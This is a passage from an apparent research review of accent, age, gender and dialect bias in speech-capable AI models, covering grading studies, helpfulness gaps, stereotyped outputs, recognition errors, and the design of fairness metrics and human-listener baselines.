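The most direct test so far comes from *The Cost of Sounding Different*, which University of Washington researchers presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026. They had four models rate synthetic voices reading identical scripts in five accents, as job interviews, presentations or English tests, on a scale from 1 to 7. The models transcribed the speech accurately but gave lower scores to Chinese and Nigerian accents. When the researchers checked the results with 52 human speakers, the gaps were larger than with the synthetic voices.

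Because the scripts were identical and the transcripts accurate, neither word choice nor transcription errors can explain the lower scores. How unfair those scores are depends on the task. An English test grades pronunciation, so it could be fair to deduct some marks for a strong accent if it makes the person harder to understand. Lower scores for the same interview answer are much harder to defend, unless the job depends on being easy to understand.

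The larger gaps with human voices fit the pattern in VoiceBench and probably arise because synthetic accents are milder. But people reading a script in a second language may also read more haltingly or use worse microphones, and a model could score them lower for that. The gap with synthetic voices is therefore better evidence that accent itself matters, though the gap with human voices is closer to what applicants would experience.

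Models that grade speech also react to volume. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) varied the volume, richness of content and emotional delivery of recordings, then had six speech models judge their quality. All six tended to favour louder audio. They also preferred richer content more strongly than human listeners did. A person who has a weak voice or sits further from the laptop could lose marks just for being quieter.

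In the same experiments, the models' explanations seldom mentioned the feature of the sound that had changed the score, and they relied on a small set of phrases. An employer who checked an explanation for bias would probably find nothing wrong with it.

People also respond less favorably to accented speech. Harvard Business Review (2026) describes an analysis of more than 5,000 TED Talks in which speakers with nonnative accents held less of the audience's attention, regardless of the quality of their content. A controlled experiment found that accented speech took more effort to follow and made the speaker seem less warm and trustworthy. Models trained on human ratings of speech could learn the same bias. Because the raters may be biased, agreement with them, the usual check on an AI judge, can't show that the judge is fair.

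### Less helpful answers

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a speaker's accent changes how helpful a model's answers are. They wrote 40 questions and made a second version of each with hesitations. A voice-cloning program read all 80 in 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six accents. Three end-to-end models answered every recording, giving 2,880 replies.

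Gemini 3 Flash rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, formality, respectfulness and how capable the reply assumed the user to be. It received only the text of the question and the reply, so the speaker's accent couldn't affect its ratings directly. For LFM2-Audio, the largest gap in average helpfulness between accents was 0.59 points, between Southern British and Eastern European voices. For Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three models, the largest gap was 0.14 points.

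The evidence for an accent effect depends on how the researchers compared the replies, and on who did the judging.

| Comparison | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each reply from 1 to 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | No significant effect of accent (p = 0.33) |
| Choose the better of two replies | Gemini 3 Flash | Eastern European voices won 142 and lost 192 (p = 0.007) |
| Pick the best and worst of six | Gemini 3 Flash | No accent significantly different from American |
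| Pick the best and worst of four | 18 people | Eastern European and Chinese significantly worse than American |

Ratings from 1 to 5 can easily miss a small difference, since Gemini gave most replies a 3. Choosing directly between two replies forces the judge to distinguish them. But the result for pairs is weaker than it seems, because the researchers singled out the accent that did worst of six. Multiplying the p-value by six to allow for that gives about 0.04. They also included the scenarios with the biggest gaps in the earlier ratings, which makes finding a gap again more likely.

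The human judgments are the strongest evidence of a difference. Like Gemini, the 18 people read the replies without knowing which accent had prompted each one, so they can't have been reacting to the speaker. According to a statistical model fitted to their choices, people would prefer the reply to an American voice over one to an Eastern European voice about 64% of the time. But replies to Indian voices ranked first and replies to Southern British voices fourth, which doesn't fit a simple preference for high-status accents.

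We also can't be sure that accent caused the differences, because each accent had only two voices. If these voices vary as much as the five in VoiceBench's side experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the model, the average of two voices has a standard deviation of 0.07 or 0.21. The gap between the highest and lowest of six such averages is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.18 and 0.54 for the two cases. So even if accent had no effect, we'd expect gaps close to the observed 0.14 and 0.59.

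LFM2-Audio's gap may also come from failing to recognize the words. When the researchers asked it to transcribe the questions, its word error rate was 57% for Eastern European voices and 15% for Southern British ones, though these figures are inflated because the model sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. Its error rate for Indian voices was 116%, yet they didn't get the least helpful replies. Still, we can't attribute all of the 0.59 gap to the model responding differently to words it recognized. The other two models transcribed all six accents about equally well, with error rates between 6% and 9%, so Qwen3-Omni's much smaller gap is a better estimate of the effect of accent when a model recognizes the words.

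The less helpful replies were rarely rude. In 88% of comparisons, the judge couldn't tell which of the two replies was more respectful. Replies that scored 1 or 2 for helpfulness were mostly generic, with a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for replies that scored 4 or 5. Eastern European women's voices got low-rated replies 42% of the time, compared with 25% for Southern British women's voices. But all except four of the 879 low-rated replies came from LFM2-Audio and the third model, OmniVinci.

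Users can't easily notice these differences because they don't hear how the assistant would have answered someone else. With voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words, a person can ask an assistant the same question in their own voice and in another, then compare the replies.

### What models assume about a speaker

Some requests have no better or worse answer, but a model's choice can still reveal a stereotype. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models recordings of real people and set five tasks: suggest hobbies for the speaker, write a short story about an imaginary person, review a job candidate, cast an actor, and profile a customer in a luxury shop. To test accents, they used recordings of 406 people, with six first languages among them, all reading the same paragraph.

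A language model then extracted the relevant details from each reply, such as the hobbies or the suggested pay. A person checked 2,280 of these details and agreed with 97% of them.

To measure how much the replies depend on the group, Lin and colleagues compare how often each detail appears. Let P(v, g) be the share of group g's replies that have value v, and let A(v) be the average of that share over all groups. Then

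distance of group g = ½ × Σ |P(v, g) − A(v)|, summed over all values v,

score = 100 × (average distance over the G groups) / (1 − 1/G).

Suppose there are only two groups, and a model suggests cooking to 60% of Spanish speakers and hiking to the other 40%, and does the reverse for Korean speakers. The average share is 50% for each hobby, so each group's distance from the average is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The score is 100 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 20, so a fifth of the suggestions to Spanish speakers would have to change to match those to Korean speakers. A score of 0 means all groups get the same mix, and 100 means no two groups share any value.

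The table shows the 12 models' average scores and how many models had a statistically significant accent effect. The last column shows results from a second test, in which 24 speakers each read 400 sentences.

| Task | Gender | Accent, 406 speakers | Models with a significant accent effect | Accent, 24 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 | 6 | 8.3 |
| Profile a customer | 10.6 | 11.7 | 3 | 6.3 |
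| Write a story | 12.1 | 9.9 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Cast an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Review a candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.0 |

Accent affected hobby suggestions about five times as much as candidate reviews. A score of 12.3 with six groups means roughly 10% of a typical group's suggestions would have to change to match the average. On hobbies, the models' accent scores ranged from 0.8 for Audio Flamingo 3 to 22.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models ranked in a similar order in the second test (a correlation of 0.76), which suggests the differences between them are real.

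But much of an average accent score can be chance. Each group has about 68 of the 406 speakers. If a model picked three hobbies for each person at random from ten equally likely ones, the groups would still differ a little, and the score would be around 9. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues shuffle the speakers between the groups 10,000 times and check how often the shuffled score is as high as the real one. They found a significant accent effect in 19 of the 60 combinations of model and task, so the effect is real but far from universal.

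Responses differed significantly by gender in 53 of the 60 combinations. The model DeSTA suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. Its score of 46 on hobbies was the highest of all. With two groups, that score means that about 54% of the suggestions still match, although Lin and colleagues describe such a score as meaning that the groups barely overlap.

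The wording of the hobby prompt limits what we can conclude from these scores. It asks the model to use the "implicit context from the audio", which invites it to guess things about the speaker from their voice. Someone who just asks for a new hobby might get less stereotyped suggestions.

The candidate reviews have the opposite problem. The 406 people read a paragraph asking someone to fetch a list of things from a shop, so the model had to assess a job candidate from a shopping request. Most models assigned everyone average competence and average pay. Lin and colleagues warn that a model can get a low score this way without being fair. The University of Washington study used scripts suited to an interview and found lower scores for some accents, so *VIBE*'s low figure is weak evidence that hiring tools treat accents equally.

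The scores also don't show the direction of a difference. If a model suggests more music and less sport to Korean speakers, the distance rises, but neither group has clearly lost anything. A shift toward lower pay, however, is plainly worse. An average over such different details doesn't show which kind of difference a model makes.

### Questions with one right answer

Accent matters much less when the model only has to choose from a list. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* used 400 exam questions per language, read by synthetic voices with three English, two Chinese and two Korean accents. With the answer options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 81.0% right with American voices, 81.1% with British ones and 80.3% with Indian ones. Reversing the options lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points for each of these accents. In Chinese, reversing them lowered accuracy by up to 6.75 points.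 Accuracy there was higher with the Northeastern accent when the voice was male, and with the Beijing accent when it was female.

A text-to-speech model produced the accents from written instructions, so they may have been too mild to cause much trouble. The test also gives a model little room to treat people differently, because it only picks an answer such as B and can't give some speakers vaguer or shorter responses.

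*VoiceBBQ* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions designed to bring out stereotypes. A story might mention an older and a younger person, and the question is which of them struggled with a phone. Some versions of the story give the answer, and for the rest the correct response is that we can't tell. American and British voices read the stories to two end-to-end models from 2024.

For Qwen2-Audio, accuracy differed between the two accents by at most 3 points in seven categories of stereotype, such as age and nationality. LLaMA-Omni's gaps were also small, except on questions that combined race and social class. When the story gave the answer to these questions, the model was right 38.9% of the time with the American voice and 63.4% with the British one. When the story didn't give the answer, and the correct response was that it couldn't tell, the model was right 99.7% of the time with the American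 voice and 83.9% with the British one. So with the American voice, the model often answered that it couldn't tell even when the story gave the answer.

*VoiceBBQ* concludes that LLaMA-Omni amplifies accent bias and that Qwen2-Audio dampens it. Most of the evidence for this seems to come from a single category, and a change in how often a model gives a definite answer isn't the same as a change in its prejudices. American and British accents are also very common in training data, so comparing them provides little evidence about the accents most at risk.

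The tests consistently show that accent can change a model's response to the same words, that the size of this effect varies greatly between models, and that it is larger when the model writes freely or gives a score than when it picks an option. The results are less consistent about which accents do worse. The University of Washington study found lower scores for Chinese and Nigerian voices. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, human judges liked replies to Indian voices best and preferred replies to American voices over replies to Chinese and Eastern European ones. A Chinese accent is the only one that did worse in both studies, and the second study had two Chinese-accented voices.

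### Can models identify accent and age?

A model that treats an accent differently often doesn't recognize it. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked their three models to name the accent in 180 recordings, the models were right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They answered American English for 95% of the recordings. Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker's gender 98% of the time but the accent only 25% of the time.

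Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial systems that converse by voice: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Synthetic voices with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Five human listeners picked the right accent in 19 of 25 judgments, but the systems mostly named the country the passage was about. GPT Realtime 2 was right in at most 1 of 15 attempts for each voice, and it once described an Australian voice as Italian, citing pronunciation features that weren't in the recording.

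Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did better. It named the accent correctly in 13 of 15 attempts for the Indian voice and 10 each for the Australian and French voices, but only 2 for the Nigerian voice and none for the Mandarin one.

The researchers found the same with age. Four adult voices, which listeners judged to be about 40 to 85 years old, read lines written for a small child, such as a complaint about a lost toy digger. The instructions told the systems to go by the voice if it conflicted with the words. GPT Realtime 2 estimated a child's age in all 40 attempts, with median estimates around five. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus gave an adult age in 2 of 40 attempts, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash in 4 and Gemini in 19.

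These scripts are extreme. The passage about Italy contains "Italy" or "Italian" 12 times, and asking one's mother for animal crackers strongly suggests a child. With neutral words, a system might rely more on the voice. But models also did poorly on neutral recordings in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026). Gemini guessed an age of 35 for almost half of the speakers and got none of those over 50 right. Qwen placed 78% of speakers aged 18 to 29 in the right age group but only 3% of those over 50.

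Models can still extract some information about a person. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly guessed a speaker's income group from their voice 51.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Most models almost never refused such requests (Qwen3-Omni refused 0.26%), but GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7%.

An accent can influence a model that can't name it. The encoder's vectors differ between accents, and any part of the model that learned to link certain sounds with good or poor ratings can use that difference directly. Similarly, people can find a speaker less trustworthy without being able to say why. Asking a model what accent it hears is therefore a poor test for bias, because a model may give an accent lower scores without identifying it, or identify it and ignore it in its answers.

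### Does transcribing first protect speakers?

A cascaded system may be a simple defence against these problems. If two speakers' transcripts are identical, any difference between its replies is due to chance. None of the end-to-end models in these tests can guarantee that.

The protection only works if the transcripts are identical, and recognition errors make them differ. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues found that newer recognisers haven't steadily narrowed the gap between accents. A cascade may therefore misunderstand some speakers instead of treating them differently for how they sound. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which tested translation of spoken English into Nigerian languages, found that the strongest cascades generally did better with British accents than with Nigerian ones, except when translating into Yorùbá.

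Recognition errors can also look like the speaker's fault. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies transcribe interview answers and have AI score them for clarity, keywords or sentiment. Suppose an answer should contain ten keywords, and a recogniser misses 2% of keywords for one applicant and 8% for another. The first applicant has an 18% chance of losing at least one keyword, and the second has a 57% chance. Nothing in the transcript would show that the applicant said the missing word, so a language model may rate the answer as less clear.

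Even a perfect transcript preserves the words and grammar of a speaker's dialect. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched people who used African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials.

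This happens with more than one dialect. Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting* reports that GPT-4 rated news texts in Nigerian English as less professional than standard English versions and described local features as errors, though the test had only four pairs of texts. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) similarly reports that large language models link different English dialects to different stereotypes.

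A recogniser that transcribes "She happy" as "She's happy" hides one of these clues from the language model. But such changes are accidental and inconsistent, and they sometimes alter the meaning. Anyone who wants the speaker's exact words, such as a court or a doctor, would object.

The topic of a request, such as visa renewal, a Nigerian school or a grandchild's birthday, can also give a model clues about the speaker, even when the grammar is standard. Bartelds and colleagues' experiments suggest that end-to-end models also rely mainly on such clues, since the words usually had more influence than the voice. Switching to a transcript might therefore remove less bias from these models than we'd expect.

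Transcription therefore protects some people better than others. Someone with a weak or unusual voice who speaks standard English and is transcribed accurately benefits a lot. A dialect speaker keeps the disadvantage that comes from words and grammar, and may also get more recognition errors. Developers can check how much transcription helps by running the same recordings through three versions of the system, which receive the audio, the recogniser's transcript and a corrected transcript respectively. A gap between groups that remains with the corrected transcript comes from the wording. The extra gap with the recogniser's transcript comes from recognition errors, and any further gap with the audio comes from how the end-to-end model handles the voice.

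### When the voice should change the answer

Removing the voice can also lead to wrong responses, because the right response sometimes depends on how the words are spoken. Bartelds and colleagues tested this with three phone calls. In one, an emergency dispatcher calls back after a hang-up, and the person who answers cries while saying that everything is fine. All four systems ended the call in all five attempts. In another, a bank employee checks a transfer of $8,400, and the customer confirms it in a frightened voice, which can mean that someone is forcing them. The systems approved the transfer in 19 of 20 attempts.

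Three of the four systems could detect the crying or the fear when the researchers asked about it directly, so they had the information but didn't use it. The systems did better on the frightened calls, escalating 15 of 20, when they were told not to approve the transfer on the words alone if the voice suggested pressure. A similar instruction for the emergency call changed the outcome in only 1 of 20 attempts. A cascade would have done no better, since its transcript of the crying caller would read the same as a calm caller's.

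In these cases, unlike in the interview scores, the voice is evidence about what the system has to decide. Fear in a customer's voice can be a sign that they aren't acting freely, but an accent has no bearing on the quality of an applicant's answer. Lin and colleagues similarly expect equal treatment only where the speaker's group is irrelevant to the request.

Adapting to a child is harder to judge. A seven-year-old who asks why the sky is blue needs simpler words than a physics student does, and a child who asks about medicine should often get a different answer than an adult would. But a model that adapts to a voice relies on an estimate of the speaker's age, which can be wrong. Suppose that 5% of a general assistant's users are young children, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 45 children and about 48 adults, so slightly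 more than half of the people given simplified answers would be adults. Those adults would probably include many with high voices or speech disorders, who already have reasons to be frustrated with voice assistants.

Guessing a speaker's age from their words is also unreliable. Nearly every system guessed a child's age for the adults who read the toddler's lines, and some adults with an intellectual disability or aphasia speak in short, simple sentences that could lead to the same mistake.

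Adapting a reply's style to a person's background has a similar risk. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) found that models adjusted their writing style to social class only slightly, and often produced a rough approximation or a caricature. They also imitated upper-class style better than lower-class style. A model that tried to sound like a working-class caller could easily come across as mocking.

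The safest adaptations do little harm when the assistant guesses wrong about the speaker. An assistant can wait longer for anyone who pauses a lot, whatever their age, and can ask an unclear speaker to confirm the one word that matters. If someone with a high voice asks whether a dog that ate raisins needs a vet, the assistant can give an answer that suits both children and adults by saying to phone a vet now, and to get an adult first if the speaker is a child.

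## What equal performance across speakers means

The same reply about a dog and raisins can suit both a child and an adult, but no system understands every speaker equally well. To decide which differences are acceptable, we need a way to measure them and a reason to think some are unfair, and both are harder to establish than they seem.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose 90% of an assistant's users get correct answers 96% of the time, and the other 10%, who share an accent, get them 86% of the time. The average accuracy is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 86 = 95%, which looks high but doesn't show that the smaller group gets wrong answers 14% of the time.

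The company then improves the system. Errors fall from 4% to 2% for the majority and from 14% to 10% for the minority.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 97.2% |
| Difference between the error rates | 10 points | 8 points |
| Ratio of the error rates | 3.5 | 5 |
| Error rate of the worst-served group | 14% | 10% |

The minority's error rate fell by more percentage points than the majority's, so the absolute gap between them shrank. But the majority's rate halved while the minority's fell by only 29%, so the ratio between them grew.

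The difference in error rates measures how many extra wrong answers a person gets. Someone with the minority accent who asks ten questions a day used to get, on average, one more wrong answer a day than other users, and now gets 0.8 more. The ratio shows which group's error rate fell by the larger proportion, but it can mislead when errors are rare. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.5% also have a ratio of 5, but the difference is one extra wrong answer in 250 questions.

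The difference also has a weakness, because it depends on what we count as a task. If a phone call has ten steps that must all go right, the majority's success rate rises from 66% (0.96¹⁰) to 82%, and the minority's from 22% to 35%. The gap in completed calls grows from 44 points to 47, even though the gap per question shrank.

Group measures also don't capture the spread among individuals. Suppose everybody in one group has an error rate of 5%, while in another group nine people in ten have 1% and the tenth has 41%. Both groups average 5%, so they count as equal on every group measure.

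When there are more than two groups, researchers often report the gap between the best and worst groups, or the standard deviation across groups. These measures can also rank models differently than the average does. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, a 2025 study of 26 accent groups, Whisper had the lower average error rate, but Meta's Seamless had the smaller gap between its best and worst accents.

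When a model passes or fails people, treating equally able people equally can also conflict with giving groups equal pass rates. Suppose 60 of 100 test-takers in one group speak English well enough to pass, and 40 of 100 in another. A perfect examiner passes 60 and 40. To equalize the rates, the examiner would have to fail some people who speak well enough or pass some who don't. Question answering mostly avoids this problem, since answering one speaker correctly doesn't prevent the model from answering another correctly.

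### A real recogniser with the same conflict

Patel and colleagues compared such measures on Dutch speech. They trained one version of a recogniser on recordings of adults, and another on the same recordings plus copies with the speed changed and parts of the spectrogram blanked out. The table shows word error rates (%) for people reading aloud.

| Group | First version | With extra copies |
|---|---|---|
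| Native teenagers | 21.5 | 18.4 |
| Native adults over 65 | 27.7 | 25.7 |
| Native children | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Non-native teenagers | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Non-native adults | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| Average | 40.0 | 37.2 |
| Other groups' average distance from native teenagers | 23.2 points | 23.6 points |
| The same distance, relative to the teenagers' rate | 108% | 128% |

Four groups improved and one stayed about the same, yet both gap measures grew because the teenagers improved slightly more than the other groups did on average. The small version of Whisper had the highest average error rate on read speech, 42.9%, but the smallest gaps, so anyone choosing a recogniser by its gaps would have picked the least accurate one.

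Patel and colleagues recommend reporting error rates separately for each group and kind of speech, with the median and standard deviation. They also recommend measuring the gap relative to the group with the fewest errors, and asking users about their experience. The improvement in the worked example would look like a setback on the relative measure, so the separate error rates are the most useful part of this advice. Readers can use them to calculate whichever gap they care about.

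Developers need to repeat the measurements after each update. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine company systems and three of their own models in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, and found that company updates did not always improve results for the speaker groups or narrow the gaps between them.

### The same result whoever asks

A model can have the same average score for two groups of speakers but fail on different questions for each. *Preservation of Language Understanding Capabilities in Speech-aware Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts a task as fair only if the model gives the same answer to every voice. The fairness score is the fraction of tasks that are fair. The study selected 2,470 reasoning prompts that people could plausibly say aloud and used cloned voices with 29 accents, plus others that varied in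 age and gender.

Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest fairness score of the four models, 83%, mostly because it got the same tasks wrong for every speaker. It answered only 8% of spoken tasks correctly. When the study kept only tasks that the model got right for at least one speaker, its score fell to 0.2%. Ultravox had the highest score on these tasks, 1.6%.

Those low scores are less alarming than they seem, because random errors alone would lower them. If a model failed at random 2% of the time, whatever the accent, it would succeed with all 29 voices on only 0.98²⁹ = 56% of tasks. The score falls as researchers add voices, and a single lucky guess is enough to put a hard task into the restricted set. To show that accents cause the inconsistency, the study would need to compare these results with 29 runs of a single voice.

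### Why a gap might be unfair

A measure can show that a gap exists, but we need an argument to call it unfair. The usual one has four premises:

1. The gap remains when speakers say the same thing.
2. The speaker's voice causes it.
3. It is unreasonable to expect these speakers to change their voice.
4. The service matters to them.

If all four are true, some people get less of something important because of a trait they can't reasonably change.

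A critic may doubt that a gap between groups of speakers would remain after a careful comparison. That objection is right about some gaps but not others. The raw results for Fair-speech show a large gap between men and women, and more errors for people aged 31 to 45 than for other ages. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* compared only groups that matched on every other recorded trait, such as ethnicity and first language, and found no reliable effect of gender or age. Black speakers still had more errors than average, and white speakers fewer.

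A test in which every speaker says the same words leaves out a dialect's grammar. That calls for a second argument, about grammar, alongside the one about voices. The two arguments would be similar, because people can't easily change their grammar either.

Proving that the voice is the cause is harder. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), no current method can change a speaker's group and nothing else. Software that converts one voice into another leaves traces in the sound, and a model may react to those. The best approach is to combine tests with different flaws. Synthetic voices avoid differences in microphones, and human recordings avoid the traces left by conversion software, so a gap that appears in both, like the lower grades for Chinese and Nigerian accents, probably comes from the voice.

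The cause of the errors may also matter less for fairness than for choosing a remedy. *Responsible Benchmarking* notes that people of low socioeconomic status in Fair-speech were more likely to have noisy recordings. If a model makes errors on someone's speech because they have a cheap phone, their voice isn't the cause, but they may be as unable to buy a better phone as to change their accent.

The claim that speakers shouldn't have to change is the most open to challenge, because people already slow down for a foreign visitor and speak up on a bad line. Whether it is reasonable to expect the same when they talk to a machine depends on how much they have to change, and how often. Speaking up once is a small favour, but hiding an accent in every call is a lasting burden. Research cited in the survey by Lin and colleagues found that users who had to alter their speech saw this as a sign that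 the technology wasn't built for them. If only some people have to adapt, the system treats them unequally even when it ends up equally accurate for everyone. A test on carefully spoken recordings would miss that burden.

A complaint about unequal performance is stronger when the stakes are higher and users have fewer alternatives. It seems weak for a song request, because users can type or pick another assistant. It is stronger for a customer whose bank has replaced its phone staff with a voice agent, or for someone who can't see a screen or read well.

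### Five cases

Fast talkers who can slow down have only a weak complaint if an assistant works less well for them, since slowing down takes a few seconds. However, they need to know that speed is the problem. They can adapt if the assistant asks them to repeat the question, but they have no reason to if it confidently answers the wrong one. People with cluttering, a disorder that makes speech rapid and irregular, can't simply slow down, so their complaint is much stronger.

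Someone whispering in a library also has a choice, though a less convenient one, since they would have to leave the room to speak normally. We might call poor results for them a product defect rather than an injustice. But the same errors meet all four premises for someone who whispers because of a paralyzed vocal fold. Several commercial systems perform almost as well on whispers as on normal speech, so a company can't easily claim that the problem is unsolvable.

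Children can't change their voices, but it's less clear that every service owes them equal results. A tax helpline can reasonably serve only adults, as long as it says so and doesn't give children bad answers, but a reading tutor has to work for children. A system that misunderstands every six-year-old and serves every adult well may still treat people equally over their whole lives, because everyone is a child once. But good service at 26 doesn't make up for failing to learn to read at six. The lifetime argument doesn't apply to accent gaps, because most people keep their accent.

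Suppose it costs $500,000 to collect and transcribe enough recordings of an accent. That is 25 cents per user for an accent with two million users, and $250 per user for one with 2,000. All four premises can hold for the smaller group, so the argument needs a fifth, that closing the gap doesn't cost too much. A company that looks only at total errors prevented will always postpone the smaller group, while one that looks only at the worst-served group could spend its whole budget on a handful of people. A reasonable compromise is to give small groups cheaper help, such as a quick route to a human agent, and to tell them openly that the system works less well for them, though anti-discrimination law may require more.

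In the last case, the gap closes because everyone's results get worse. Suppose the company in the worked example gives all its users a cheap recogniser with a 20% error rate. The difference falls from 10 points to 0 and the ratio from 3.5 to 1. The harm shows up only in the average error rate and the worst group's error rate, which rises from 14% to 20%.

A formula that combines accuracy with equality can have the same flaw. A study of speakers with cleft lip and palate, *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Fairness* (2026), uses the score

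fairness score = −α × (average error rate of the two groups) − β × (difference between them),

where α and β set how much each part counts. Suppose a company raises the majority's error rate from 4% to 14% to match the minority's. The average across the groups rises from 9% to 14%, and the difference falls from 10 points to 0, so the score improves whenever β is more than half of α. At exactly half, the score depends only on the error rate of the worse-served group. A researcher who doesn't want to reward sabotage should therefore keep β at or below that value.

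Competition is an exception. If an employer ranks applicants by automatically scored interviews, each applicant's chances also depend on how well the system recognises the other applicants' speech. Making recognition equally poor for everyone could then help applicants who were previously at a disadvantage. But it would also make the ranking less accurate, so improving recognition for those applicants is better.

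### Human listeners as the standard

Some speech is hard for people too, so we might call a system fair if it understands each group as well as a human listener does. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared speech recognisers with human listeners on speech from Dutch children, older Dutch adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. The recognisers performed about as well as native Dutch listeners and sometimes better, and Google Telephony, a system for phone speech, did best. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and say that the choice of recordings influenced the conclusions.

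A test using children's speech shows how uncertain such results are. In Huisman's thesis, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (2026), 20 adults transcribed 40 sentences spoken by children aged 7 to 11, hearing each once. Their word error rate was 17.6%, against 12.8% for Google Telephony and 18.5% for a recogniser trained on Dutch and Flemish adults. None of the differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the listeners and the systems were equally accurate. Judging from the published test statistics, Google's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points higher than the listeners' to 9 points lower.

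The answer also depends on which people do the listening.

- **Contact with the group.** Singh (2026), in *Human vs AI*, tested ten young men on Dutch teenagers' speech. Those who regularly talked with teenagers had an error rate of 16.6%, compared with 21.4% for the others and 12.8% for Google Telephony. In Huisman's test, however, parents and caretakers did no better than other adults.
- **The listener's own dialect.** In a student project by Popa, in *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, recognisers made fewer errors on Flemish than Dutch listeners did. Flemish listeners would be a tougher and more relevant comparison, since they are the people Flemish speakers usually talk to.
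- **Knowing the speaker.** *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) tested recordings of a Czech speaker with slurred speech and a breathing tube in the throat. Strangers had an average character error rate of 118%, so they understood essentially nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them, at 42%, beat the recogniser built for that speaker.

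Matching how well strangers understand a speaker would be a useless goal for the Czech speaker and too low a goal for a Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria, a condition that impairs control of the speech muscles. Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) studied the Dutch speaker in *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*. Listeners and three standard recognisers all got more than 70% of the words wrong on average, so a system that only matched the listeners would be no use to this speaker. Recognisers trained further on the person's speech did much better than the listeners, though their error rates still exceeded 23%.

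Equal error rates can also lead to unequal outcomes. In Huisman's test, people left out many more words than the recognisers did, perhaps because they wrote nothing when unsure, while recognisers usually write their best guess. In conversation, a person who misses a word can ask for it again, whereas a recogniser's wrong guess can go straight into the answer. Transcribing one clip at a time gives people no chance to ask, which takes away much of what makes them good listeners.

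A system can do at least as well as human listeners for every group of speakers and still have a gap between groups. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, current recognisers sometimes surpass people in noise. A system might be better than human listeners for speakers of standard English but only as good for everyone else.

Human performance is most useful as a minimum standard for a system. If people who know an accent understand a recording and the system doesn't, the system has failed to use information that is in the sound. If those listeners also fail, the recording may be too poor for anyone to understand, or the system may need to learn how that particular speaker talks.

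### Overlapping groups and small samples

Every speaker belongs to several groups at once, and a performance gap can be larger for some combinations of groups than for others. *Responsible Benchmarking* describes earlier Dutch research in which the gap between male and female speakers was smallest among children, and the gap between age groups was largest among women. Separate averages for age and gender would have hidden both patterns.

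But splitting people into finer groups quickly leaves too few in each. Two genders, four age bands and six accents make 48 combinations. Detecting a 10-point gap in word error rate takes 35 speakers per combination, or 1,680 in total. Fair-speech has 593 speakers, which would be about 12 per combination if they were evenly spread. With that many, only gaps of about 17 points or more could be detected reliably.

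Small groups also produce false alarms, and the more groups there are, the larger the gap between the best and worst measured results tends to be by chance alone. If 26 accent groups have the same true error rate and each measured rate has a standard error of 2 points, that gap is typically about 8 points. Among the combinations of speaker traits in the Fair-speech analysis, Whisper did worst on a group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it did much better on Native Hawaiians overall than on Black speakers. *Responsible Benchmarking* warns that results picked from the extremes are especially likely to be wrong. A researcher who finds a group with an extreme result should record new speakers from it before drawing conclusions.

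The results also depend on which groups are compared. In tests by Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, language proficiency and severe speech impairment affected most systems more than age, gender or region did. Researchers with few speakers might learn more by comparing beginners with fluent speakers than by dividing people into many regions.

Researchers should average each person's results before averaging the group, so that people who contributed more speech don't count for more. The two sentences that listeners in Huisman's test found hardest, with error rates of 81% and 56%, came from the same nine-year-old. Without knowing that, we might conclude that nine-year-olds are unusually hard to understand.

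*Responsible Benchmarking* removes speakers whose error rates are extremely far from the average, because a few outliers can distort a small group's result. That makes sense for estimating how the group performs overall, but some of the people removed may be the ones the system serves worst. Researchers can report the group average without these speakers, then list their error rates separately and find out what went wrong.

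## Harm to users and legal protection

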